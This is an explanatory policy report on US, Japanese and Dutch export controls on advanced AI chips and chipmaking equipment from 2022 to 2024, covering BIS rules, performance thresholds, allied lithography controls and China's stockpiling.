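The United States had long aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in technology, an approach that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called a "sliding scale". In his *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), delivered on 16 September, he abandoned that approach for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, saying that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

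Under a sliding scale, officials relax the limits as technology advances, and the buyer gets each generation a few years late. If the aim is the largest possible lead, they can leave a limit unchanged while the best products move further beyond it. The Diplomat's *Bargaining Chips* pointed out that the fixed limits in the October 2022 rules would cover more goods as advanced technology became ordinary. A government can tell when it is two generations ahead, but the new aim has no obvious stopping point because a lead can always be larger.

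Sullivan said the controls on Russia had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could harm adversaries as well as prevent dangerous sales. More than thirty governments had joined the controls on Russia within weeks, but the United States acted alone when it restricted China's chip industry three weeks after Sullivan spoke.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule of 7 October, gives reasons more closely tied to weapons. According to BIS, China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its citizens. BIS also cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

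BIS justified countrywide restrictions on China by citing its policy of military-civil fusion. Under earlier rules, Americans generally needed a licence to assist a foreign weapons programme only if they knew they were doing so. BIS argued that fusion made links to weapons programmes too hard to detect. The 2017 AI plan gives this argument some support, but the argument seems to have no clear limit, since it applies to any capable chip and any Chinese buyer.

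American officials sometimes went beyond the military case for the controls. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and chip design, and that "No way are we going to let them catch up." In the CSIS study *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, Allen and Goldston (2025) quote this as a clear outline of American strategy. Allies who already suspected Washington of commercial motives found it harder to endorse an effort to stay ahead of China than a limit on weapons research.

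### The rules of 7 October 2022

At the end of August 2022 BIS told Nvidia and AMD that they could no longer freely sell their best processors to China, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), an article for the American Society of International Law. Five weeks later BIS issued general rules, which took effect in stages over the next two weeks. Most license applications faced a presumption of denial.

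The new code 3A090 covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and whose speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits, was at least 4,800. A second code covered computers containing such chips.

Suppliers also needed a licence for many less powerful chips and computer parts if they knew these would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 5,100 of Nvidia's A100 processors would reach the 64-bit threshold.

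**Chip factories.** The factory controls applied to any plant in China that made at least one of these products:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, or with non-planar transistors, which rise from the silicon surface instead of lying flat on it;
- DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less (half the distance between neighbouring lines in the circuit);
- NAND flash memory, which keeps data without power, with 128 or more layers of cells.

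A supplier needed a licence to send such a factory any item under American jurisdiction for developing or producing chips, even if the item was not otherwise restricted. If the supplier did not know what the factory made, the requirement covered only production equipment, materials, software and technology on the control list. The limit for logic chips was the 16/14-nanometre generation, which the State Council had set as its goal for 2020.

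BIS listed 11 types of deposition machine under the new code 3B090. These machines deposit cobalt, tungsten and other metals to form the tiny contacts and wires that connect transistors. One entry covers machines that can fill a contact with metal and leave no gap wider than 3 nanometres. Exporters needed a licence to send any of the 11 types to China, whatever the receiving factory produced. BIS also restricted supplies to Chinese companies developing or producing their own chipmaking equipment.

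The rules required American companies and individuals to get a licence to ship, help to ship or service even wholly foreign goods if they knew that an advanced Chinese factory would use them. BIS based this requirement on its power to regulate American support for weapons of mass destruction. It reasoned that work on advanced chips "could involve" such support, a judgement that Allen and Goldston call novel. After the announcement, many American executives, engineers and scientists in China's chip industry resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other posts.

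To control goods made abroad with American technology, BIS wrote new foreign direct product rules for advanced chips and for supercomputers. It also extended the Entity List version of the rule to 28 Chinese organisations, including national supercomputing centres, the chip designer Phytium and the surveillance companies Dahua and Megvii. BIS explained that ordinary controls would miss many supercomputer parts because companies made them outside the United States.

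One provision regulated exports from China. A Chinese company that used American software to design a chip above the 3A090 limits needed a licence to send the production technology to a factory abroad. BIS cited past cases of Chinese-designed chips ending up in military use.

Foreign companies with factories in China received some relief. BIS reviewed applications to supply their plants case by case if the owner was headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix obtained one-year licences. Until April 2023, a temporary general licence also let companies from many countries keep using Chinese plants to assemble and test restricted chips for customers outside China.

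BIS expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year. About 1,600 would be for chips and computers, 50 would fall under the new equipment code, and 25 would fall under the factory and toolmaker controls. These numbers are a poor measure of how much each control mattered, because few companies will spend money on an application that BIS has said it will probably refuse. The factory controls also applied to everything an advanced plant buys from American suppliers, even though BIS expected few applications under them.

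### Why the rules cover several stages at once

The controls work together. If BIS had restricted only finished chips, a Chinese AI company unable to buy an A100 could have turned to the previous stage of the supply chain.

A Chinese company could design a similar chip and order it from TSMC. TSMC's factories rely on American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule applies to the finished chip. The company also needs an American licence to send the production technology abroad if it used American software to create that technology.

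It could turn to SMIC instead. SMIC would then need machines, spare parts and technicians for its advanced factory. The factory controls restrict American machines and parts, and the control on American persons restricts the technicians. If SMIC asked a Chinese toolmaker for help, the toolmaker would have trouble importing components for its machines.

SMIC's one good remaining option would be to buy a Dutch or Japanese machine that did not depend on American technology and have foreign engineers maintain it. The American Society of International Law's article identified this weakness within months, noting that the Dutch companies ASML and ASM International and Japan's Tokyo Electron could make equipment outside the reach of the foreign direct product rules. The United States could restrict the best AI chips largely alone, since American companies designed them and nearly every advanced factory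 used American machines, but it could not do the same with chipmaking equipment for long.

The rules also left Chinese companies able to use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on processors in data centres abroad. One commenter warned BIS that even Wassenaar members might offer such access unless other governments adopted similar controls. In its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS acknowledged the concern and said it was still considering a response.

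### From the A800 to the October 2023 formulas

The 2022 limit on chips was only slightly below the performance of the A100, which Nvidia had introduced in 2020. Nvidia's data sheet lists the A100 at 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplied by the bit length of 8, that is 4,992, about 4% above the limit of 4,800. Its NVLink connections to other processors carry 600 gigabytes per second, so the A100 met both conditions.

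In November 2022 Nvidia began offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with the same computing speed but slower connections. NVLink carried 400 gigabytes per second and the standard PCIe connection added 64, for a total of 464. This was below the threshold of 600, so the control did not cover the chip. The newer H800 was a similar version of the H100.

Connection speed matters because companies train large AI models on thousands of processors that constantly exchange results. Slower connections make some processors wait, but engineers can reduce the delay by dividing the work differently, and work that fits on one processor is barely affected. BIS later judged that the Chinese versions offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, according to Allen and Goldston.

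In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. It wanted to include chips below the old limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as Export Compliance Daily quoted it. The new test starts from total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the highest theoretical number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula counts this as two operations, as manufacturers' data sheets do. Bit length is the size in bits of the larger number in the multiplication. If the formula gives different results for a chip at different bit lengths, the highest one counts.

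The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area, in square millimetres, includes the whole of every logic die made with non-planar transistors. For data-centre chips, BIS set these limits:

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
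| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A new licence exception still allowed exporters to ship data-centre chips in the second group to China, but they had to notify BIS first. Chips for other purposes, such as gaming, fell outside the code if their TPP was below 4,800.

The density limits make it harder to avoid the limit on total performance by splitting a design into smaller chips. If a company divided the A100's design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would also have a third of the area, so its density would remain 6.04 and it would still need a licence. With four equal chips, the TPP of each would fall to 1,248 and the control would no longer apply, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many processors to do the same work.

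The calculation for the A100 can also start from its 16-bit speed. The data sheet gives 312 trillion operations per second, which is 156 trillion multiply-accumulates:

TPP = 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

The 8-bit figures give the same answer. Nvidia also advertises higher speeds for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but BIS counts only the ordinary, or dense, speed. For the H100 in its fastest common form, the SXM module, the data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, so the figure used in the formula is half that, 1,979.

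The table applies both versions of the rule to four Nvidia chips. The H20's speed figure comes from specifications that circulated among analysts and customers in late 2023. Its die area is the same as the H100's because it uses the H100 design with many of the computing units switched off.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | NVLink (gigabytes per second) | 2022 rule | Die area (mm²) | Density | 2023 rule |
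|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 600 | licence needed | 826 | 6.04 | licence needed |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 400 | outside | 826 | 6.04 | licence needed |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | licence needed | 814 | 19.4 | licence needed |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 900 | outside | 814 | 2.91 | outside |

The A800 fails the 2023 test because the test no longer takes its slower connections into account. The H20 passes very narrowly. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the level at which the density limit drops from 3.2 to 1.6, and its density is 2.91.

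The large die helps the H20 qualify. At the same performance, a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have a density above 3.2. Switching off computing units lowers the chip's performance but leaves its area, as BIS measures it, unchanged. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon to stay below a density of 1.6, and a lithography machine can print only about 858 square millimetres in one exposure. A single-die chip therefore had a practical ceiling of 2,400 TPP, and Nvidia came close to it.

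The formulas ignore some of what makes a processor useful. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP but the same NVLink speed, and it reads its memory faster, at about 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. The H20 is much weaker for training, which depends heavily on arithmetic. But when a trained model generates an answer, the processor often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating, so the H20 suited that work. The US government later reconsidered whether Nvidia could sell it and the more powerful H200 to China.

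BIS also closed some geographical gaps in October 2023. It extended the chip licence requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, but with a presumption of approval for most buyers there. It also required licences for companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or another arms-embargoed country, even for their operations elsewhere.

A companion rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), extended the controls to more types of chipmaking equipment. It also moved the deposition tools controlled in 2022 from their separate code into existing equipment codes, which BIS thought would make compliance and enforcement easier worldwide.

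### Why Washington moved first

According to The Diplomat, the United States had sought its allies' agreement for months before October 2022 but had not secured it. BIS went ahead anyway. In remarks to Reuters that Allen and Goldston quote, an American official acknowledged that the unilateral controls would "lose effectiveness over time" without other countries.

BIS defended its decision mainly by citing the need to act quickly. When companies complained that they had no time to prepare, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking machines and stockpile supercomputer parts. The same reasoning applies to long negotiations with allies, especially once news of them leaks. BIS also skipped the usual public consultation for newly identified technologies and took comments only after the rules were in force.

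The need to act quickly explains the timing of the American controls better than it explains the lack of preparation. China had published its chip goals in 2014 and its AI goals in 2017, so Washington could have spent some of the years before the 2022 controls working with allies on compatible laws. When the controls came, few allies had the legal powers to match the full set quickly.

The United States could also start alone, because foreign competitors would need time to catch up with its chip designers and toolmakers. Washington could use that time to persuade their governments to adopt similar controls. By December 2022 the Netherlands and Japan had reportedly agreed to restrict exports of some equipment.

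American companies told BIS that foreign manufacturers would "design out" American parts, making the controls harmful and ineffective. BIS responded by narrowing the controls, considering in licensing decisions whether foreign suppliers could replace an item, and granting temporary permissions to companies in allied countries. These changes reduce the incentive to avoid American suppliers but cannot remove it while foreign competitors are free to sell.

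BIS said it would replace its 2022 controls if a multilateral regime adopted equivalent ones. A year later, it still described its equipment controls as an interim step "pending adoption through the Wassenaar Arrangement". Russia could veto that adoption, and Wolf and Weinstein had already judged this official route to a shared list unworkable.

The American rules fully included only two of the proposed regime's seven features, and only under American law. The United States could single out China, and it could restrict unlisted goods based on who would use them or for what purpose. No other government had agreed to the list of chips and machines, to a presumption of denial or to joint enforcement, and there was no standing body to settle such questions.

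The rules only partly eased trade among partners. BIS gave allied companies' factories in China case-by-case review, and in 2023 it made it easier for Americans to work for companies from close allies. But the 2022 rules did not include the exemption from foreign direct product rules that BIS had offered partners in its controls on Russia.

The control on American persons went further than allies' controls on their own citizens. One commenter told BIS that allies had long had powers to stop their citizens from assisting weapons programmes. But none had declared that helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips could in itself count as such assistance. A Dutch or Japanese engineer could therefore lawfully take over work that an American colleague had to give up.

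## Japan and the Netherlands restrict chipmaking equipment, 2023 to 2024

The October 2022 rules left Dutch and Japanese toolmakers free to sell China machines that American companies could no longer sell. In late January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict some of those sales, but they published nothing, which gave Beijing less to retaliate against. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because the three governments had yet to settle some details.

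People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the Dutch and Japanese governments would restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment to China and stop their companies from selling replacements for the restricted American tools. CSIS reasoned that EUV scanners needed little negotiation, because the Dutch had licensed none for China since 2019, and that i-line machines were too old to matter. That left the three kinds of DUV machine. CSIS expected the governments to restrict only the most advanced kind, immersion machines, as a US national commission on AI had recommended in 2021.

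CSIS was right about immersion machines but wrong about the legal basis the Dutch would use. The Dutch chose Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, the "public security" clause, so they did not have to connect each machine with a weapons programme. CSIS had expected them to rely on Article 4, which concerns weapons of mass destruction. It also expected both allies to copy the American distinction between Chinese-owned and foreign-owned factories in China. The Dutch order does not make this distinction, though officials can still make it when they decide on licences.

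### Japan's 23 items

Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, announced the Japanese controls on 31 March 2023. The government did not need a new law because a cabinet order under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act already covered chipmaking equipment in general terms, according to *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang, 2023). The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) only had to amend the ordinance that lists the details. The amendment raised the number of controlled categories from 10 to 33. METI issued the final text on 23 May, and it took effect on 23 July, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*.

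The new items cover most stages of chipmaking:

| Step | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | tools that lay down cobalt, tungsten or ruthenium; tools that grow silicon-germanium crystal |
| Lithography | 4 | immersion scanners; machines that coat and develop resist for EUV; EUV pellicles (thin covers that protect the photomask) |
| Etching | 3 | tools that cut holes under 100 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep |
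| Cleaning | 3 | tools that strip residues in a vacuum before copper goes on |
| Heat treatment | 1 | tools that remove gaps inside a thin film |
| Inspection | 1 | tools that check EUV photomasks |

The United States had asked Japan to follow its lead, but Japan's list of machines was longer than the American one. CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary of the draft by a Japanese export control association, compares the list with 3B090, the American code for 11 types of deposition machine. One Japanese entry covered about 95% or more of that code, and Japan's other ten deposition entries covered machines that 3B090 did not. BIS lengthened its own list in October 2023.

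In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), Nishimura denied that Japan was following anyone. He said that the measure differed in content from the American one and that "we do not have any particular country in mind". The licence requirement applied to every destination. When a reporter pointed out that China took about 30% of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment, Nishimura replied that the measure was a control, not a ban, and that exports would go ahead as usual if officials saw no risk of military use.

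Japan's licensing system lets exporters use simplified procedures for 42 destinations, but not for about 160 others, including China. According to CISTEC, METI compiled the list of trusted destinations by taking the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, removing Russia and Japan itself, and adding Taiwan and Singapore.

A Japanese company can therefore make repeated shipments to a South Korean customer under one general licence, but it must normally apply for a separate licence for each sale to a Chinese customer. Nakagawa and colleagues identify only one alternative, a licence that METI may grant for sales to a single buyer with which the exporter has a continuing relationship. Jiji Press described the rule as having exports to China in mind in the headline of its report, *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023).

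Japan's easier treatment of trusted countries does not cover the technology for designing or making the new items. To share that technology, a Japanese company needs the single-buyer licence or an individual one, even if the recipient is American. Wolf and Weinstein had wanted members of their proposed regime to remove such barriers among themselves.

### The Dutch order and its two measurements

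Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament about the plan on 8 March 2023, in a letter published as the Dutch government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). She did not mention China, Japan or the United States. She set out three aims for export controls on chip technology:

- to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses, such as military ones;
- to prevent unwanted strategic dependencies in the long term;
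- to preserve Dutch technological leadership.

Only the first of these aims is traditional. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* called the framework a noteworthy expansion of the usual justifications. The third aim resembles Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead and is close to the commercial protection that Wolf and Weinstein wanted their regime to rule out. Article 9 allows member states to act only for public security or human rights, which may be why the order does not mention technological leadership. It refers to advanced weapons and to unspecified long-term effects on the security of the Netherlands and its allies.

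Schreinemacher would have preferred a Wassenaar control, and she promised to propose one, but she thought it unlikely to succeed because Russia could block it. Article 10 of the EU regulation offered a second route to joint controls by letting member states apply a control that another member state has introduced. No government had used it before, and she doubted that many would now, since few EU countries have such machines to export.

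The Netherlands published its order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), in the Staatscourant, the official gazette, on 30 June. It took effect on 1 September and requires a licence to export the listed goods from the Netherlands to anywhere outside the EU. The list was much shorter than Japan's. It covered certain lithography machines, three kinds of deposition tool, EUV pellicles and the equipment for making them, as well as specially designed parts, software and technology. The ministry expected 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year after that.

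Two measurements decide whether a DUV lithography machine is on the list. The first is its resolution, the smallest feature it can print in a single exposure. The order sets the limit at 45 nanometres and uses this formula:

resolution = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. In air it cannot exceed 1, but the water in an immersion machine raises the limit, and ASML's immersion machines reach 1.35. The best DUV machines, dry or immersion, use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. For an immersion machine the result is

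0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 35.7 nanometres,

which is within the limit. A good dry machine has an aperture of 0.93, and its result of 51.9 nanometres is outside.

Wassenaar's list had the same 45-nanometre limit but used a multiplier of 0.35 in the formula. This gives 50 nanometres for an immersion machine, so the machine is not controlled. The Netherlands and Japan both used 0.25 instead, and changing that one constant brought immersion machines under control while leaving dry ones out.

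The second measurement is overlay, which is how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one already printed on the wafer. It matters most in multi-patterning, where several exposures have to line up. The Dutch order covered only machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) identified them as the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion models. The order did not cover the company's older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

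Japan's entry for lithography had no overlay limit, so from July 2023 Nikon, Japan's maker of immersion machines, needed a licence for its whole immersion range, while ASML could sell two of its models to China without one.

### From American to Dutch licences for older machines

That difference lasted only a few months in practice. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended American control to the older ASML machines if they were going to certain advanced Chinese factories. Its equipment rule did this by removing the de minimis threshold for lithography machines of this class.

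ASML now needed licences from the Dutch government for its newer immersion machines and from the US government for some sales of its older ones. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*.

The Dutch government responded in September 2024 by listing the older machines itself. The Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) added immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. This listing replaced the American licence requirement for the NXT:1970i and 1980i, so ASML would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

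Reinette Klever, by then the trade minister, gave security as the reason. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) added that officials would judge each application separately, "so this is not an export ban". The change tightened controls by requiring a Dutch licence to export these machines to any buyer outside the EU, whereas BIS had been concerned with advanced Chinese factories. It also returned licensing decisions from BIS to Dutch officials, who could be more lenient. They expected nine applications at first and five a year afterwards.

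The Dutch government announced a second extension of its control list, adding a very limited number of technologies from April 2025 (*Klever*, 2025). Japan proposed tightening its own controls in January 2025. CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025) lists testing and measurement equipment, design software and materials among the subjects of the proposal.

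### The three countries' rules side by side

The table shows the rules on chipmaking equipment as they stood in the autumn of 2024, after the first Dutch extension.

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed items | a broad range of tools, extended in October 2023 | 23 types added in 2023, including all immersion lithography | most immersion lithography, three kinds of deposition tool, EUV pellicles |
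| Destinations | China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries | all, with simplified licences for 42 | all outside the EU |
| Named buyers | Entity List, including Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers | a list limited to weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | no list under export control law |
| Unlisted goods | licence needed to supply advanced factories and toolmakers in China | licence needed only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | much the same as Japan |
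| Citizens' services | licence needed to help advanced Chinese factories | controls only for weapons of mass destruction | controls only for weapons of mass destruction |
| Goods made abroad | foreign direct product and de minimis rules | no real equivalent | no real equivalent |
| Licensing policy for China | presumption of denial for Chinese-owned advanced factories | individual review, reportedly without a presumption of denial | case-by-case review |

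Most of the table's information on the allies' powers comes from Allen and Goldston's study for CSIS, which compares those legal powers. The last row is the least certain, because governments rarely publish how they decide on licence applications. Dutch policy may have been stricter in practice than on paper. A law firm noted on JD Supra in 2023 that the Dutch government had announced no presumption of denial, but the firm expected it to refuse licences for China anyway.

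The differences matter most for goods that are on no country's control list. Suppose a Chinese company wants an ordinary dry lithography machine for the less demanding layers of the 7-nanometre chips its factory makes. ASML and Nikon may sell it one, as long as the machine is outside American jurisdiction and they see no link to weapons. An American company needs a licence to supply the factory with even an unlisted tool, and BIS will probably refuse it. Servicing machines already installed in such factories later became a separate dispute.

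Wolf anticipated most of this in February 2023, before either ally had published anything. Leaving aside joint sanctions such as those on Iran, he thought the understanding was probably the first time since the Cold War that allies had joined to control specific items against a particular country outside the regimes and not in response to an invasion. He saw it as evidence that plurilateral controls could work, and he expected more to follow.

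He also told the Senate committee which American controls the allies would not adopt. They would not restrict their citizens' work for advanced Chinese factories, and they would have nothing like the Entity List. They reportedly would also not control supplies for Chinese supercomputers or for Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment. The published rules largely matched his description. Leaving out the equipment makers could weaken the controls over time, because a Chinese company that can buy Dutch or Japanese components has a better chance of building its own version of a restricted machine.

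The phrase "against a particular country" describes what Washington wanted better than what its allies enacted. Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch rules name China, and a Japanese company needs a licence to export an immersion scanner even to the United States. The understanding came closer to a common list than to any other feature that Wolf and Weinstein had called for, but each government still chose its own items and thresholds.

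Allen and Goldston add that controls based on lists alone are easy to avoid. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to send hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, where the licence requirement did not apply. This was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Starting production abroad is far harder for lithography machines than for chemicals, so the example probably applies better to simpler tools and parts.

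### What China bought before the rules took effect

Japan and the Netherlands moved more slowly than the United States. BIS put its October 2022 rules into effect within two weeks, before most buyers could react. The Japanese and Dutch governments both announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan's controls took effect more than nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls almost eleven months after. On the day of Schreinemacher's letter, ASML said in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that the controls would take time to become law.

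The Dutch order took effect in September 2023, but the government licensed ASML to keep shipping its best immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and later models, to China until the end of the year, according to TMTPost's *ASML* (2023). ASML did not expect licences for Chinese customers from January 2024. Shortly before the deadline, the government withdrew part of one licence, for NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) said this affected a small number of customers. Because the policy was case by case, officials could treat Chinese orders differently from January without changing the rule.

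Chinese chipmakers used the weeks before the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect to import more equipment. Allen and Goldston cite a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, which found that imports of chipmaking equipment rose 72%, from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

ASML's accounts show the same surge over a longer period. China's share of its sales of new machines rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, and was 49% in each of the first two quarters of 2024. The company's total sales in China, including services, were about €2.9 billion in 2022, €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024.

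Allen and Goldston call this a massive stockpiling effort made possible by the delay. The figures support only part of that claim, because they count every kind of machine and China was also building many factories for older chips, which no government had tried to prevent. ASML attributed much of its growth to orders from earlier years. It had filled less than half of its Chinese orders while demand elsewhere was high, then caught up when other customers postponed deliveries.

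American toolmakers had no such grace period, because US controls had been in force since October 2022. Lam Research still took 48% of its revenue from China in the third quarter of 2023, and Applied Materials took 44% in the three months to October. If their sales to China boomed on a similar scale, the allies' delay cannot explain all of the boom in Dutch and Japanese sales.

In January 2024, ASML estimated that the new export restrictions would affect 10 to 15% of its 2023 machine sales in China, or roughly €640 million to €960 million out of about €6.4 billion. This gives a rough idea of how much the delay was worth. The amount is far less than the total increase, but it covers the machines that mattered most. A scanner delivered in December 2023 can print chips for many years, and what Chinese factories made with the stockpiled tools became an important test of the controls.

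### Why the allies did less, and why Washington objected

Both governments lacked some of the legal powers behind the American rules. A Dutch minister would have needed EU sanctions to restrict a particular Chinese company, and those require the agreement of every member state.

The law does not explain the overlay limit of 1.50 nanometres or the licences that ran until the end of 2023, because Article 9 required neither. The Dutch government changed the limit by a simple ministerial order in 2024 and ended the licences at its own discretion. Allen and Goldston leave open whether poor American diplomacy or weak political will in allied governments was more to blame.

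Trade with China gave both governments a reason for caution. The 30% share that the reporter cited to Nishimura was for Japan's whole equipment industry. The controls covered only very advanced machines, so he could answer that companies expected a limited effect. Schreinemacher described the Dutch selection as "surgical", meant to avoid needless disruption and to take account of fair competition between countries. ASML confirmed in June 2023 that it expected no material effect on its results. A ban on all supplies to advanced Chinese factories, as in the American rules, would have made such assurances harder to give.

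The allies also had reason to fear Chinese retaliation. China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, warned in March 2023 that "China won't just swallow this", and Chinese officials at the World Trade Organization pressed the American, Japanese and Dutch governments to notify members of their arrangement. Country-neutral wording let ministers reply that the controls did not single out China. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) presented neutrality as ordinary Dutch policy. The wording almost certainly did not mislead Beijing, but it let both sides avoid a public confrontation.

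American critics largely rejected this. They argued that the allies' companies could still supply goods and services that American companies had to withhold, so China lost less than Washington intended and American toolmakers lost more than their rivals. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McGuire (2025) proposed using the American rules on foreign-made goods as leverage, by suspending key allies' exemptions from those rules until their restrictions fully matched American ones.

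CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* puts more of the blame on the US government, arguing that uniquely broad American controls have convinced Chinese chipmakers that American suppliers are unreliable and have sped up their efforts to replace them. If so, American toolmakers would keep losing customers even for products they are still allowed to sell, because Chinese chipmakers have to consider what BIS might restrict next.

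## More governments adopt controls outside Wassenaar, 2024 to 2026

The Japanese and Dutch controls of 2023 came out of talks with Washington about one industry, semiconductors. In 2024 a larger group of governments began acting together outside the Wassenaar Arrangement because its common control list had become hard to expand. According to the law firm Covington, Russia and a few other members had vetoed additions to the list since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

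### Wassenaar minus one

The vetoes blocked only the last step of Wassenaar's procedure, which was adding a technology to the common list. Experts from the willing countries could still discuss a technology, decide which versions of it were sensitive and agree on the wording of a control. Wassenaar allows its members to control more than the list requires, so each government could then write the same entry into its own law. This became known as "Wassenaar minus one", the one being Russia. Covington names the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Italy among the countries that developed matching entries with the United States.

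CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* finds it impractical to expel Russia from Wassenaar or to replace the regime. Expelling Russia would require Russia's own vote. Members could leave and found a new regime, but many countries' laws refer to the Wassenaar lists, and European governments worry that a new group would openly target China. National controls avoid these problems and are quicker, since Wassenaar can take up to three years to add a technology.

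CSIS dates the French measure to February 2024, the British to March, the Canadian to June, the Italian to July and the Spanish to August. Finland followed in September and Norway in October. The Norwegian government said that effective control was "dependent on as many countries as possible to introduce the same controls".

Finland's main employers' federation complained that the deadlock in Wassenaar had led to more unilateral and uncoordinated decisions, even within the EU. The German engineering association VDMA wanted Wassenaar members to adopt the proposals they had discussed even if Russia vetoed them. Two Swedish industry groups preferred a separate EU regime.

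### The American rule of 6 September 2024

The United States joined in with BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024). BIS described the new controls as the product of extensive discussions with international partners. They cover quantum computers, some metal 3D printers and several technologies for making or studying advanced chips:

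- dry etching machines of two kinds, one that removes material in all directions and one that cuts mainly downwards;
- masks for EUV lithography;
- scanning electron microscopes designed for imaging chips, and software that can reconstruct a chip's layout from such images;
- the technology for making gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side.

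Chipmakers are adopting gate-all-around transistors for their newest generations, around 3 and 2 nanometres. The American control covers the process recipes a factory follows but, as Covington points out, not a chip's layout file or the software used to design the chip. The microscopes and the layout software matter because together they help an engineer copy somebody else's chip.

Most of the new items have 9 as the third character of their code, as in 3B903, and BIS calls them the 900 series. Exporters need a licence to send them anywhere in the world, unless an exception applies. BIS presumes approval for most Wassenaar members, presumes denial for China and other countries of concern, and decides case by case for the rest.

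The main exception is License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC). It lets companies ship an item without an individual licence to any country that has an equivalent control on that item, and onwards from one such country to another.

BIS could not use its ordinary Country Chart for this, so it drew up a separate table that matches each item with the countries eligible for it. The chart has a row for each country and a column for each reason for control, so it works best when partners adopt a whole set of controls together. By 2024 the partners had adopted different parts of the set at different times. Canada, for example, controlled all the low-temperature electronics under code 3A901, while Australia controlled only one of the two groups.

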